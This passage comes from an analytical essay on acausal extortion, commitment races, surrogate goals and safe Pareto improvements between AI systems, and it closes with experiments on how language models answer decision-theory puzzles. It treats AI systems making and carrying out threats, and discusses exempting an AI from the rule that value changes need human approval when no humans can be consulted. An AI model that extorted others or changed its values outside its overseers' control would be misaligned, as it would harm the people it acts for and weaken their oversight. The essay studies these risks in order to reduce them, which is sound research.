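Agents that cooperate this way still have to choose one of many possible compromises. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might be a natural choice, because plausible axioms support it and agents elsewhere could discover it too. But the Nash solution needs a disagreement point, which is usually the outcome if talks fail, and these agents never hold talks.

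One candidate is the outcome in which each agent pursues its own values. Another is the outcome Nash proposed in 1953, in which each agent picks the fallback that most improves its share. Treutlein gives an example in which the choice between these outcomes matters a lot. Here his two players are called Alice and Bob, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Alice helps Bob | Alice pursues her own ends | Alice harms Bob |
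|---|---|---|---|
| Bob helps Alice | 4, 4 | 5, 2 | 2, −4 |
| Bob pursues his own ends | 2, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, −3 |

If Alice and Bob start from 3 each, the Nash solution is for both to help, and each gets 4. But Alice can also harm Bob, which lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 6. If they start from that outcome, the product of their gains is largest when Alice gets 4.75 and Bob gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 he would get if the two ignored each other. Bob then always helps, while Alice helps a quarter of the time and otherwise pursues her own ends. (Treutlein prints the result as 5.5 and 2.75, which are Bob's and Alice's gains over the starting point.)

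In this example, Bob only has to believe that Alice will mostly leave him alone if he helps and will harm him if he doesn't. Nobody has made a threat. Treutlein proves that such beliefs can form a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is its best one given what that action implies about the others. The belief that both will help is also an equilibrium. Correlation between their choices is therefore compatible with both extortion and fair cooperation.

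Treutlein gives two reasons to avoid the starting point with the threat. Alice would need to be able to commit to an act she wouldn't otherwise choose, and it seems reasonable for Bob to refuse to be coerced. He finds it plausible that threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but he doesn't derive this from the model. The small game also left open whether Bob should refuse.

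Starting from the outcome in which each agent pursues its own values has a different problem when there are three or more agents. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own values. The first two could get 8 each by cooperating on a goal they share, but the third would then get only 5. The first two have no reason to accept a compromise that guarantees the third its 15, because no such compromise can give them 8 each.

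The third agent might call this a threat, but the other two would gain from working together even if they had never thought about the third. Treutlein therefore proposes a fallback that allows for such alliances but excludes harm that serves only to improve an agent's bargaining position. Each agent's fallback is the most it could get if all the others did what was worst for it, choosing only from acts that belong to an efficient plan for some group. In the example, this gives all three agents a fallback of 5. The rule sets a clear baseline, but agents that could do better with a different baseline would still need a reason to adopt this one.

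### Why a threatener would rather bluff

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI system might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. This idea, now called Roko's basilisk, differs from the strict case in that the system could later find out what people had done. But it couldn't send a threat back in time, so its targets would have to work out the threat themselves.

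*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 guide for people distressed by such ideas, reprints a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky on the subject. He first argues that by the time a system could punish people, they would already have made their decisions, so punishing them would use up resources and gain it nothing. This argument relies on causal decision theory (CDT), and Yudkowsky acknowledges that theories which recommend cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, including his own, cast doubt on the argument.

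Yudkowsky therefore adds a second obstacle. A threatener would most like the target to believe the threat and give in, so that the threatener need not use any resources to carry it out. Similarly, a player in a prisoner's dilemma would like to defect while the other player expects conditional cooperation. The target would need very detailed knowledge of the threatener to rule out a bluff. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target even on purpose.

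The small game shows how much difference this knowledge has to make. Suppose a threatener that only bluffs gets paid with probability *q*, and one that would carry out the threat gets paid with probability *q* + *d*. The bluffer expects 3*q*. The sincere threatener expects 3(*q* + *d*) − (1 − *q* − *d*), so it does better only if *d* is above (1 − *q*)/4. If targets never pay bluffers, sincere threateners do better only if they get paid more than a quarter of the time. A target that can't tell the two apart pays both equally often, so *d* is 0 and every threatener does better by bluffing. A target that realizes this has no reason to pay.

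A commenter on the guide objects that a system might still carry out its threat if doing so made payment even slightly more likely. That would be correct if enough were at stake. If payment were worth 1,000 to the threatener instead of 3, *d* would only have to be about 0.001. But *d* has to come from what the target knows about this particular threatener. A person who vaguely imagines a future AI system will imagine the same thing whether or not the real system would punish anyone.

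A target that reasons vaguely also can't tell which threat to fear. One can imagine a second system that punishes everyone who helped the first, just as No-mega rewards those who refuse Omega. If the two systems are equally likely and equally harmful, complying doesn't reduce the target's expected harm, and the target loses whatever it gives up.

An acausal threat also requires most of the effort to come from the target. A company that receives a ransom note learns of the threat whether it wants to or not, but the target of an acausal threat has to model the threatener before it has anything to respond to. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would go to such lengths to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. If the target never models the threatener, its behaviour can't depend on what the threatener would do, and a threatener that predicts this gains nothing by being sincere.

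These arguments give good reason not to worry about Roko's basilisk. The guide adds that if the danger were real, thinking about it would probably make it worse. However, others can't assess all of Yudkowsky's case, because he chose not to describe some further obstacles he said he knew of, in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit.

### When AI systems model each other well

Yudkowsky's second obstacle depends on people knowing little about the threatener. He allows that two AI systems might overcome it if they knew each other well enough and were strongly motivated to cooperate. In a comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Wei Dai agrees that acausal extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AI systems. But he is "pretty worried" about what will happen once people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument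 about human ignorance would no longer apply. He thinks fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence.

An AI system that shares human values could also be a target. If it controlled resources on people's behalf and decided it had to give some of them to a distant threatener, people would lose those resources even though they hadn't modelled anyone themselves.

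Such a system could avoid exposing itself to threats by not thinking about distant agents at all, but it would also give up trade, which requires the same modelling. In the earlier example, it would lose 2 units for each missed trade. It could study only agents that offer something, but it might have to model an agent in some detail before it could tell an offer from a threat. If the agent turned out to be making a threat, the system could still refuse to give in, but the threatener could be just as unwilling to back down.

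A distant threatener would also struggle to learn how a particular target decides. It can't obtain the target's code, so it would have to reason from the kinds of AI systems that civilizations tend to build. It would then be predicting how a class of systems decides, like the prediction from eye colour. A single system's refusal would deter nobody unless its decision was linked to those of many others in the class.

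### Norms among many civilizations

Critch thinks an agent that can deal with one distant civilization can probably deal with a great many, so he finds it misleading that stories about acausal extortion usually involve one threatener and one target. He expects these civilizations to form something like a society, whose members produce things many others value and influence which kinds of behaviour the rest tolerate. Members could refuse to trade with civilizations that break the society's norms.

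In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that many of these norms would protect boundaries. A boundary here is something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting it means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is inside. Such a norm would count against harming someone to extract a payment. Critch thinks moral philosophy has long been a rough attempt to work out which norms would be widely agreeable, but he doesn't claim that AI systems would automatically discover or obey them.

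An embargo could make extortion unprofitable even if no target resisted. Suppose a civilization gains 2 from each of 100 trading partners and could take 3 from each of 10 targets. Extortion would bring in 30, so the civilization would lose overall if more than 15 partners stopped trading with it. If it gained only 0.2 from each partner, extortion would still be profitable even if all of them stopped trading with it. Embargoes are therefore weakest when the gains from trade are small, as in the lower rows of the table of gains above. Partners that join an embargo also give up their own gains from the trade, and they have to know who the extortionists are without ever observing them.

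Critch's early 2026 follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to explain how beings with no contact could arrive at the same norm. It starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris but can't communicate. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, and each is more confident of this if both know that the other is also guessing. With ten more people in the same position, each can be even more confident about where most will go, and so has more reason to make the trip.

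Critch then imagines a very diverse population of civilizations that must each answer a question such as "is stealing good or bad?" Every civilization is trying to give the most common answer, and they all know this. They have no shared history, so they can rely only on general reasoning and on what they know about the pressures that successful civilizations face. Norms that help civilizations survive and grow at many scales have an advantage, because they tend to support larger populations.

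Critch explicitly assumes that the agents in the game share a goal, consider the same question and choose between only two answers. He then claims to derive which answer a wide range of real agents would expect to win. He doesn't infer that the winning answer is morally true. It also doesn't follow that agents will act on that answer, since an agent can know which answer most others would give and still gain by ignoring it.

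The common answer also depends on how the question is framed. A commenter under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a civilization that condemns stealing from its own members and approves of stealing from outsiders. It could accept "bad" as the common answer about stealing in general, but would consider the question badly framed because it combines two different things. If the questions were separate, the common answers might be that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. The same could happen with extortion, because the pressures Critch describes give a civilization stronger reasons to stop its members from preying on one another than to spare distant strangers who can't retaliate.

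The review of *Acausal normalcy* raises related doubts. Critch has produced little mathematics to support the central role he gives to boundaries. People's moral ideas may reflect circumstances peculiar to humans, while distant civilizations may share concerns that nobody on Earth has thought of. The usual reason to be nice to others, that they will be nice in return, is weaker for an agent that has little to fear from them.

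It is also unclear whom the norm would protect. The reviewer suggests that humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or that the way they treat animals may already have marked them as defectors whom others are allowed to exploit. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* compares humanity to explorers who stumble into a jungle. The creatures there may have developed norms among themselves, but those norms needn't help newcomers who don't know how to behave.

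A norm against extortion would be good for many civilizations to share, and selection pressures and embargoes give some of them a reason to support it. But the existing arguments assume that the civilizations have something to gain from one another, can recognize violations and agree on who belongs to the group.

### Does the lack of contact protect the target?

Unlike someone extorting a neighbour, a distant threatener can't see whether its target has paid. It has to predict this, and its mistakes make paying less attractive. Suppose the target believes with probability *r* that a sincere threatener exists, and that such a threatener misjudges the target's decision with probability *e*. If the target pays, it loses 3 + 10*re* on average, because the threatener sometimes harms it anyway. If it refuses, it loses 10*r*(1 − *e*) on average. Paying is better only if *r*(1 − 2*e*) is above 0.3.

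| Chance that the threatener misjudges the target | Paying is better if a sincere threatener is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 35% or more | never |

A target with contact can often see that a threatener exists and has committed itself, so *r* may be close to 1. Without contact, the target has only its own reasoning, and *r* may be tiny. The threatener also has less power over the target, since it can act only in its own region. It could create things there that the target hates, but this wouldn't matter to a target that cares only about its own surroundings.

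In other ways, distance helps the threatener. Nobody can arrest it or damage its reputation, and the target can't announce a policy of refusing. The target could threaten to create things in its own region that the threatener hates, but the threatener would have to infer this threat, just as the target had to infer the original one.

The lack of contact makes extortion much harder for people, and for AI systems that can only guess at what distant agents are like. It matters less for systems that can model each other almost perfectly, because *e* is then close to 0 and each knows whether the other is sincere. Two such systems could still settle on incompatible policies, as firm agents do in a commitment race. If that happened, they could not warn each other, withdraw their demands or find out that the harm had taken place.

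## Reducing the damage when threats are carried out

Two updateless agents with incompatible policies may clash, and a threatener may then carry out a threat it never expected anyone to refuse. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that if such clashes used up even a small share of the world's resources, the losses could be enormous on some moral views. They consider trade between groups with different values the most likely route to a very good future, but worry that threats could undo the benefits.

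### What a few carried-out threats could cost

Suppose that agents spend 98 per cent of all resources on things that some moral view considers good and 2 per cent on carrying out threats. If a unit spent on harm cancels one unit spent on good, the future is worth 98 − 2 = 96 out of a possible 100. If it cancels 40 units, the future is worth 98 − 80 = 18. If it cancels 50, the future is worth 98 − 100 = −2.

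Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why harm might weigh this heavily. Some views give suffering more weight than happiness. Others limit how good the future can be but not how bad, and add up the good and the bad separately. It could also take far fewer resources to produce something terrible than to produce enough good to make up for it. If agents spent a large share of their resources on carrying out threats, the future could lose most of its value even on views that give harm no extra weight.

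Extortion could also do a lot of damage when targets always give in. People with the best values may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. They aren't sure that a legal system able to do this would be stable or acceptable to everyone. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that if nobody prevents threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

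The argument covers what would follow if threateners carried out enough threats, but doesn't establish that they will. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they "have not particularly dug into this issue". They add that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the topic can make threats more likely.

### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

Carried-out threats could be made less harmful even if agents never stop making threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* lists a 2017 article by Tobias Baumann as the first devoted to this idea. Baumann proposed that an agent adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the agent originally cares about.

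Suppose the target in the small game pays in response to 60 per cent of threats, perhaps because it can't convince threateners that it would refuse more often. It then changes its values so that it minds anyone building a certain useless metal cube exactly as much as it minds the original harm. It therefore pays equally often to prevent either. The threatener would lose 0.9 by building the cube and 1 by doing the original harm.

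| | Threat of the original harm | Threat to build the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target pays 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Threatener's loss if it carries out the threat | 1 | 0.9 |
| Threatener's average gain | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Target's average loss, judged by its original goal | 5.80 | 1.80 |

The threatener earns slightly more by threatening to build the cube, so it makes that threat instead. The target pays as often as before, but when it refuses, the threatener builds a cube that harms nothing the target originally cared about. The target's average loss falls by 4, and the remaining 1.8 comes entirely from the payments.

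A surrogate goal can also help a target that never pays. If 20 per cent of threateners make threats regardless of the target's policy, a refuser in the small game loses 2 on average. If these threateners threaten the surrogate goal instead, the refuser loses nothing as measured by its original goal, and each threatener saves 0.1.

The threatener must find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. Suppose the target privately regards the cube as harmless and pays only half the time to prevent it. Threatening to build the cube then earns 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05, so the threatener returns to the original threat. It also returns if the cube instead costs 1.5 to build, because the new threat earns only 1.2. The target could attract threats to the surrogate by paying more often, but it would then lose more in payments and invite more threats.

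The threatener also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the target is pretending and would never pay to prevent the cube, it expects payment only 54 per cent of the time and will switch only if the cube costs less than about 0.48. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for work on this topic, DiGiovanni (2026) suggests compensating threateners for this risk with a cheaper surrogate threat.

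But a threatener that loses less when the target refuses has reason to make threats more often. The chance of payment it needs for a threat to be worthwhile falls from 25 per cent to 23 per cent if it loses 0.9 from a refusal, and to 14 per cent if it loses 0.48. The target should therefore design the surrogate to reduce the threatener's loss no more than necessary.

DiGiovanni points out that the agent could get this effect without changing its values, by adopting a policy of conceding to threats against the surrogate as often as it would concede to equally believable threats against its original goal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, study how to build surrogate goals into AI agents based on language models.

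### What makes an improvement safe

The surrogate goal benefits both sides however often the target pays, so nobody has to know how often that is. If the target pays with probability *p*, the threatener gains 0.1 × (1 − *p*) from the change and the target gains 10 × (1 − *p*). A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

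Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 for players who leave a game to delegates. The players don't know how their delegates will play and don't assign probabilities to the possibilities. By default, they tell the delegates their true payoffs, but they can also agree to have the delegates pursue different ones. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the delegates would reach in game *G*, and let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s true payoff. A game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if it is certain that

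*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*,

and if at least one outcome that might have occurred in *G* gets strictly better for someone.

To prove this without knowing Π, we need assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses essentially the same two as the original paper. First, players never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the others do, and removing the worse action doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs, so that a payoff *v* in one game becomes *mv* + *b* in the other, with *m* positive.

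Giving delegates new goals works only if others can verify the goals, which requires a clear view of how the delegates decide. That may be possible for some AI systems, but it seems infeasible when the people deciding have a stake in the decision. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts or a concern for reputation could enforce such promises, and the players can pursue their own interests throughout.

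In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed part, and if both do, they go to war. Suppose both countries expect to win the disputed part, which is worth 5. No outcome can give both of them 5, because the highest total available is 7.

The two countries can agree to play a token game first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised in advance what to do in each case. For example, if only one country wrote "navy", they draw lots for the entire seaway, and the country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of winning. Getting the entire seaway is worth 8 and losing it is worth −1, so the lottery is worth 5 to the country that wrote "navy" and 2 to the other.

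| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First chooses announcement, second navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

In the last case, the countries toss a coin to decide whether to share the disputed part or fight a real war. Each original payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries have no reason to choose differently. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, which doesn't fit its own formula.) In both games, a country should choose the navy if it is more than 77 per cent confident that the other will choose announcement. Neither country ends up worse off, whatever they would have done originally. If both would have sent their navies, the chance of war is halved.

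This works because the countries can raise their total payoff by letting one of them control everything. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no such rescaling exists in a two-player game if two or more of the default outcomes are efficient, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. The rescaling must leave the payoffs of efficient outcomes unchanged, and a formula *mv* + *b* that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged. In the milder game of Chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, so a token game can't reduce the damage from the crash.

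Players have more options if they can prove what they would have done by default. They can then promise to replace each bad outcome directly, without rescaling the others, and an SPI exists whenever default play could lead to an outcome that they could improve on. Proving default play is a demanding requirement, but a player might meet it by publicly deciding to copy somebody else's strategy. Players could also promise not to use certain actions. Determining whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large games.

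### Programs that renegotiate

AI systems that can read each other's programs may be able to verify how each would have bargained by default. They could then bargain as before, and if the talks failed, they could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Armies have sometimes done something similar by letting two champions fight on their behalf. In Fearon's dispute over a territory, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A simulated war with the same chances of winning would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, because neither side would suffer the losses from fighting.

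In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the programs carry them out.

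The agents' proposals for improvements won't always match. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each owner, and failing to meet is worth 0. Each assistant demands its own owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so the meeting doesn't take place. Their programs could switch to the third slot instead. But one program might propose tossing a coin between the first two slots, which is worth 2 to each owner on average, while the other holds out for something better. The assistants would then have the same dispute over improvements that they had over slots.

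The researchers partly solve this problem by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failed negotiation. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap for which no alternative there is better for one side without being worse for the other. Each program can vary its set depending on its opponent, so an assistant can offer a fallback to an opponent that would otherwise refuse everything, and withhold it from one that would accept a better outcome for the assistant's owner.

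The first assistant can add to its set every outcome that gives the second owner exactly 1 and its own owner at least 1. The second owner would get 1 anyway if its assistant conceded completely and accepted the first slot, so it gains nothing by holding out for this offer. The second assistant can make the same offer in reverse. Their sets then overlap at the outcome that gives each owner 1, and they meet in the third slot.

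Offers like these guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, so neither does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The players might not do better, though. If the first assistant offered the coin toss as a fallback, the second would have a reason to refuse the first slot, since it could get 2 for its owner instead of 1.

In the small game, the efficient outcomes are no threat, where each side gets 0, and payment, where the threatener gets 3 and the target gets −3. The guarantee is therefore 0 for the threatener and −3 for the target. If the target refused a threat, the programs could have the target throw away 3 units instead of suffering the threatened harm. The target would then lose as much by refusing as by paying, and the threatener would keep the 1 unit it would have lost by carrying out the threat.

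The proof makes strong assumptions. The players submit their programs independently, read each other's programs exactly and know all the payoffs. If two programs have the same expected payoff, each player chooses the one more willing to renegotiate. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback offer. The researchers find this last assumption plausible because the fallback never gives the other side more than it would get by conceding, so the other side has no reason to punish the player who offers it.

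DiGiovanni describes two objections to the assumption about punishment. First, an agent might bargain harder against every agent that meets a crude test, such as using SPIs at all. Second, the published version makes the fallback available to any program willing to renegotiate in this way, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects that a conditional offer would fix the second problem but hasn't confirmed this formally. In unpublished work, he and his colleagues found that the main argument doesn't seem to require the players to commit independently, and they want to check this more carefully.

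### Raised demands when conflict becomes cheaper

Agents may take more risks if conflict does less damage. Suppose that in the small game, a target that refuses a threat throws away 3 units and the threatener loses nothing. Making a threat is then worthwhile if there is any chance that the target will pay. A target that had deterred threats by always refusing would now receive them and lose 3 units each time instead of nothing.

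The same can happen with simulated wars. In the version of Fearon's dispute where A didn't know B's costs of war, B always gave in to a demand for just under 0.7, but gave in to a demand for just under 0.9 only if its costs were high. Suppose A now thinks high costs are 40 per cent likely. If refusal leads to a real war, the larger demand is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 to A, which is less than 0.7, so A makes the smaller one. If refusal leads to a simulated war and B still gives in as often as before, the larger demand is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, so A makes that one instead. B's average share then falls from 0.3 to 0.28, so B would have done better to insist on real wars.

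An SPI makes everyone better off only compared with the strategies they apply it to, and A has now applied it to a more aggressive strategy. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. Under one of them, *participation independence*, an agent demands no more from an opponent that takes part in the SPI than it would have if that opponent had opted out, as in Friendly's promise to Clippy.

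The stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, requires the agent to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that would otherwise demand 50 per cent might demand 60 per cent from everyone, whether or not they take part, because it expects most of them to use the SPI. This agent meets the first condition but fails the second, and its higher demand could cause a real conflict with an opponent that doesn't use SPIs. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary, and DiGiovanni treats the question as open.

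### An improvement on which alternative?

Oesterheld points out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. In the example with the cube, the target lost 5.8 without a surrogate goal and 1.8 with one. But a target that can credibly change its values might also be able to commit to refusing all threats. If threateners learned of this commitment and responded to it, the target would lose nothing. A surrogate goal is better than no surrogate goal, but this doesn't explain why the target should choose it over a different policy.

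One response is to look for a change that would improve any policy the agents might choose. The renegotiation programs are meant to do this, since they can use any way of bargaining as their default. A surrogate goal partly does this too. Even a target that refuses every threat does better with a surrogate goal if some threateners ignore its policy and threaten the surrogate instead.

Another response is for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal first, which leaves its bargaining position unchanged, and only then decide whether to commit to refusing threats or making higher demands. The argument for adopting the goal then doesn't depend on which policy the agent later chooses, though it does require this order.

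### Acting too late

Suppose the target plans to adopt the cube as a surrogate goal next year but fixes its policy on threats today. By its present values, it loses 3 by paying and nothing if a threat against the cube is carried out. It will therefore want to bind its future self to refuse all threats against the cube. A threatener who foresees this will threaten the original harm instead. If the target adopts the goal before fixing its policy, it will already care about the cube and will have a reason to concede as often as before.

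The order of events could matter long before anyone builds the system that will have the surrogate goal. In Oesterheld's example, someone expects an AI system to manage his resources in 20 years. If he makes riskier decisions until then because he knows the system will have a surrogate goal, other parties may have good reason not to accept that goal. A threatener may also have bound itself to a particular harm before the target adopts the surrogate goal, in which case it can't switch to threatening the surrogate.

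Agents or their developers could also make SPIs impossible by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to stop it from acquiring bad ones. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult people. A hasty commitment to a fixed demand and a fixed punishment could also leave an agent unable to accept a less destructive outcome later.

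The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will "likely" use SPIs by default, though it thinks this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely. The systems or their overseers might lock out the option by mistake, and it is unclear whether general progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Even if the option remained open, the systems might not use it before a conflict broke out. The Center gives no probabilities, so its view is more a reason to keep the option open than a forecast of how often agents will use it.

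The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to write a checklist of ways developers could lock out SPIs, and has begun to test whether current models endorse such commitments (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). Trying to prevent lock-out could backfire, because an AI system that had learned to avoid binding itself too early might put off the commitments an SPI requires, such as adopting a surrogate goal before anyone threatens it.

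## What language models do in tests of threats and decision theory

The argument against extortion requires systems that can predict one another, settle on a policy and keep to it even when doing so harms them. Language models, the AI systems that write text and increasingly act through software, are the obvious candidates to test for these abilities. Most experiments test only one ability at a time.

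### Opinions about Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the earlier puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, except that the box that may hold $1,000,000 is closed. The box with $1,000 is still open. CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT and the logical decision theories recommend taking only the closed one.

In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. According to the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models were more likely to take one box if they reasoned better about decision theory or scored higher on general tests of ability.

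The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers. Guessing gets 40 per cent of these right, so a model that scores 70 per cent probably knows only about half the answers. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, and Epoch AI records how often that view matches EDT's recommendation.

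Agreement with EDT is a poor guide to how a model would respond to extortion, since a model could side with EDT on every question and still be easy to extort. EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem, but in Mechanical Blackmail an EDT target pays, while an updateless one refuses.

Some of the questions about attitudes also measure something else. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a training program will make another AI system behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 was asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. It answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could also answer "no" because they think the assistant has no duty to mention the program's effect.

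A LessWrong user gave Newcomb's problem to the models available in June 2025, and all of them took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added the Smoking Lesion, a puzzle in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. CDT recommends smoking. On the usual reading, EDT recommends against it, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. These models took one box and chose to smoke.

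Functional decision theory gives the same pair of answers, but so might someone with no theory, who takes one box because people who do so get rich, and smokes because smoking does no harm in the story. The models have probably also read many discussions of both puzzles. The post therefore varied the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and the open box holds $900,000. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000, so even EDT recommends taking both, while a model that had merely memorized the popular answer would still take one.

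Neither puzzle tests whether a model is updateless. A model could take one box in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging once it knows the coin landed tails.

### Why more intelligence may not settle the matter

The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing work by Cooper and colleagues, says in its 2026 agenda that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. If so, we can't assume that systems will correct a bad decision theory as they become more capable.

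For example, suppose a CDT system expects to face Newcomb's problem twice next week. One predictor examined it yesterday, and another will examine it tomorrow. The system can rewrite itself today. Making itself take one box from tomorrow's predictor gains it $999,000. Doing the same for yesterday's predictor would only cost it $1,000, because that predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. So the system rewrites itself to take one box from tomorrow's predictor and both boxes from yesterday's.

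An updateless system would take one box both times and would judge the CDT system's policy to be a $999,000 mistake. The CDT system disagrees, even after finding the closed box empty. It reasons that the box would have been empty anyway and that it at least collected the $1,000. Greater intelligence might only make each system better at following its own theory.

The same split could affect threats. A CDT target would want to commit to refusing threateners who study it after the commitment, but it has no reason to refuse those who studied it before. The Center suggests that future AI systems' incentives to use safe Pareto improvements could likewise depend on the attitudes of earlier systems or of people, even if nobody deliberately locked those attitudes in.

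Ordinary training may not help much either. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog points out that current methods depend on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at questions that nobody can check by experiment or mathematics. Researchers can check what a theory recommends, which is why the 407 factual questions are part of an index of such reasoning, but they have no similar way to check which theory a model ought to follow.

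### What trial and error teaches

A system might also come to follow a decision theory by learning which acts bring rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when other parties respond to a learner's policy as well as to its acts. In its example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is always careful may cut it off more often. An experiment that varied the car's driving style from day to day, without telling other drivers, would miss this effect.

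Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward each act will bring and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose acts are all optimal given that the learner follows it.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 on average and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the learner's policy, taking both boxes on a particular occasion earns 5 more than taking one. So if the learner settles on any policy, it will be to take both.

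The result also covers symmetric games against an opponent that follows the same policy. In the earlier game of Chicken, the only ratifiable policy is to swerve half the time. Two such learners would crash in a quarter of their encounters and average 1.5. If both always swerved, they would get 2 each, but each would then discover that it could get 3 by not swerving.

In the small game of extortion, the target loses 3 each time it pays and 10 each time it refuses. The theorem implies that a learner that keeps receiving threats, however rarely, can't settle on refusing them, even if refusing would deter most threateners. Its policy of refusing could last only if the threats stopped altogether, because it would then have no chance to learn that it loses less by paying.

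Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always picks the city it currently rates higher keeps switching between the two.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which developers train mostly by having them imitate text and then reinforcing successful responses. But a similar pressure could arise if developers trained copies of a model against one another. Suppose 60 per cent of the copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 3.4. If training reinforces whatever scores above average, it reinforces defection until every copy defects and gets 1, although each would have got 3 if all had cooperated. A model trained this way might take one box when asked about Newcomb's problem and still defect against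 its own copy.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

Only theorists used to study program equilibrium, but language models can now write the programs it involves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

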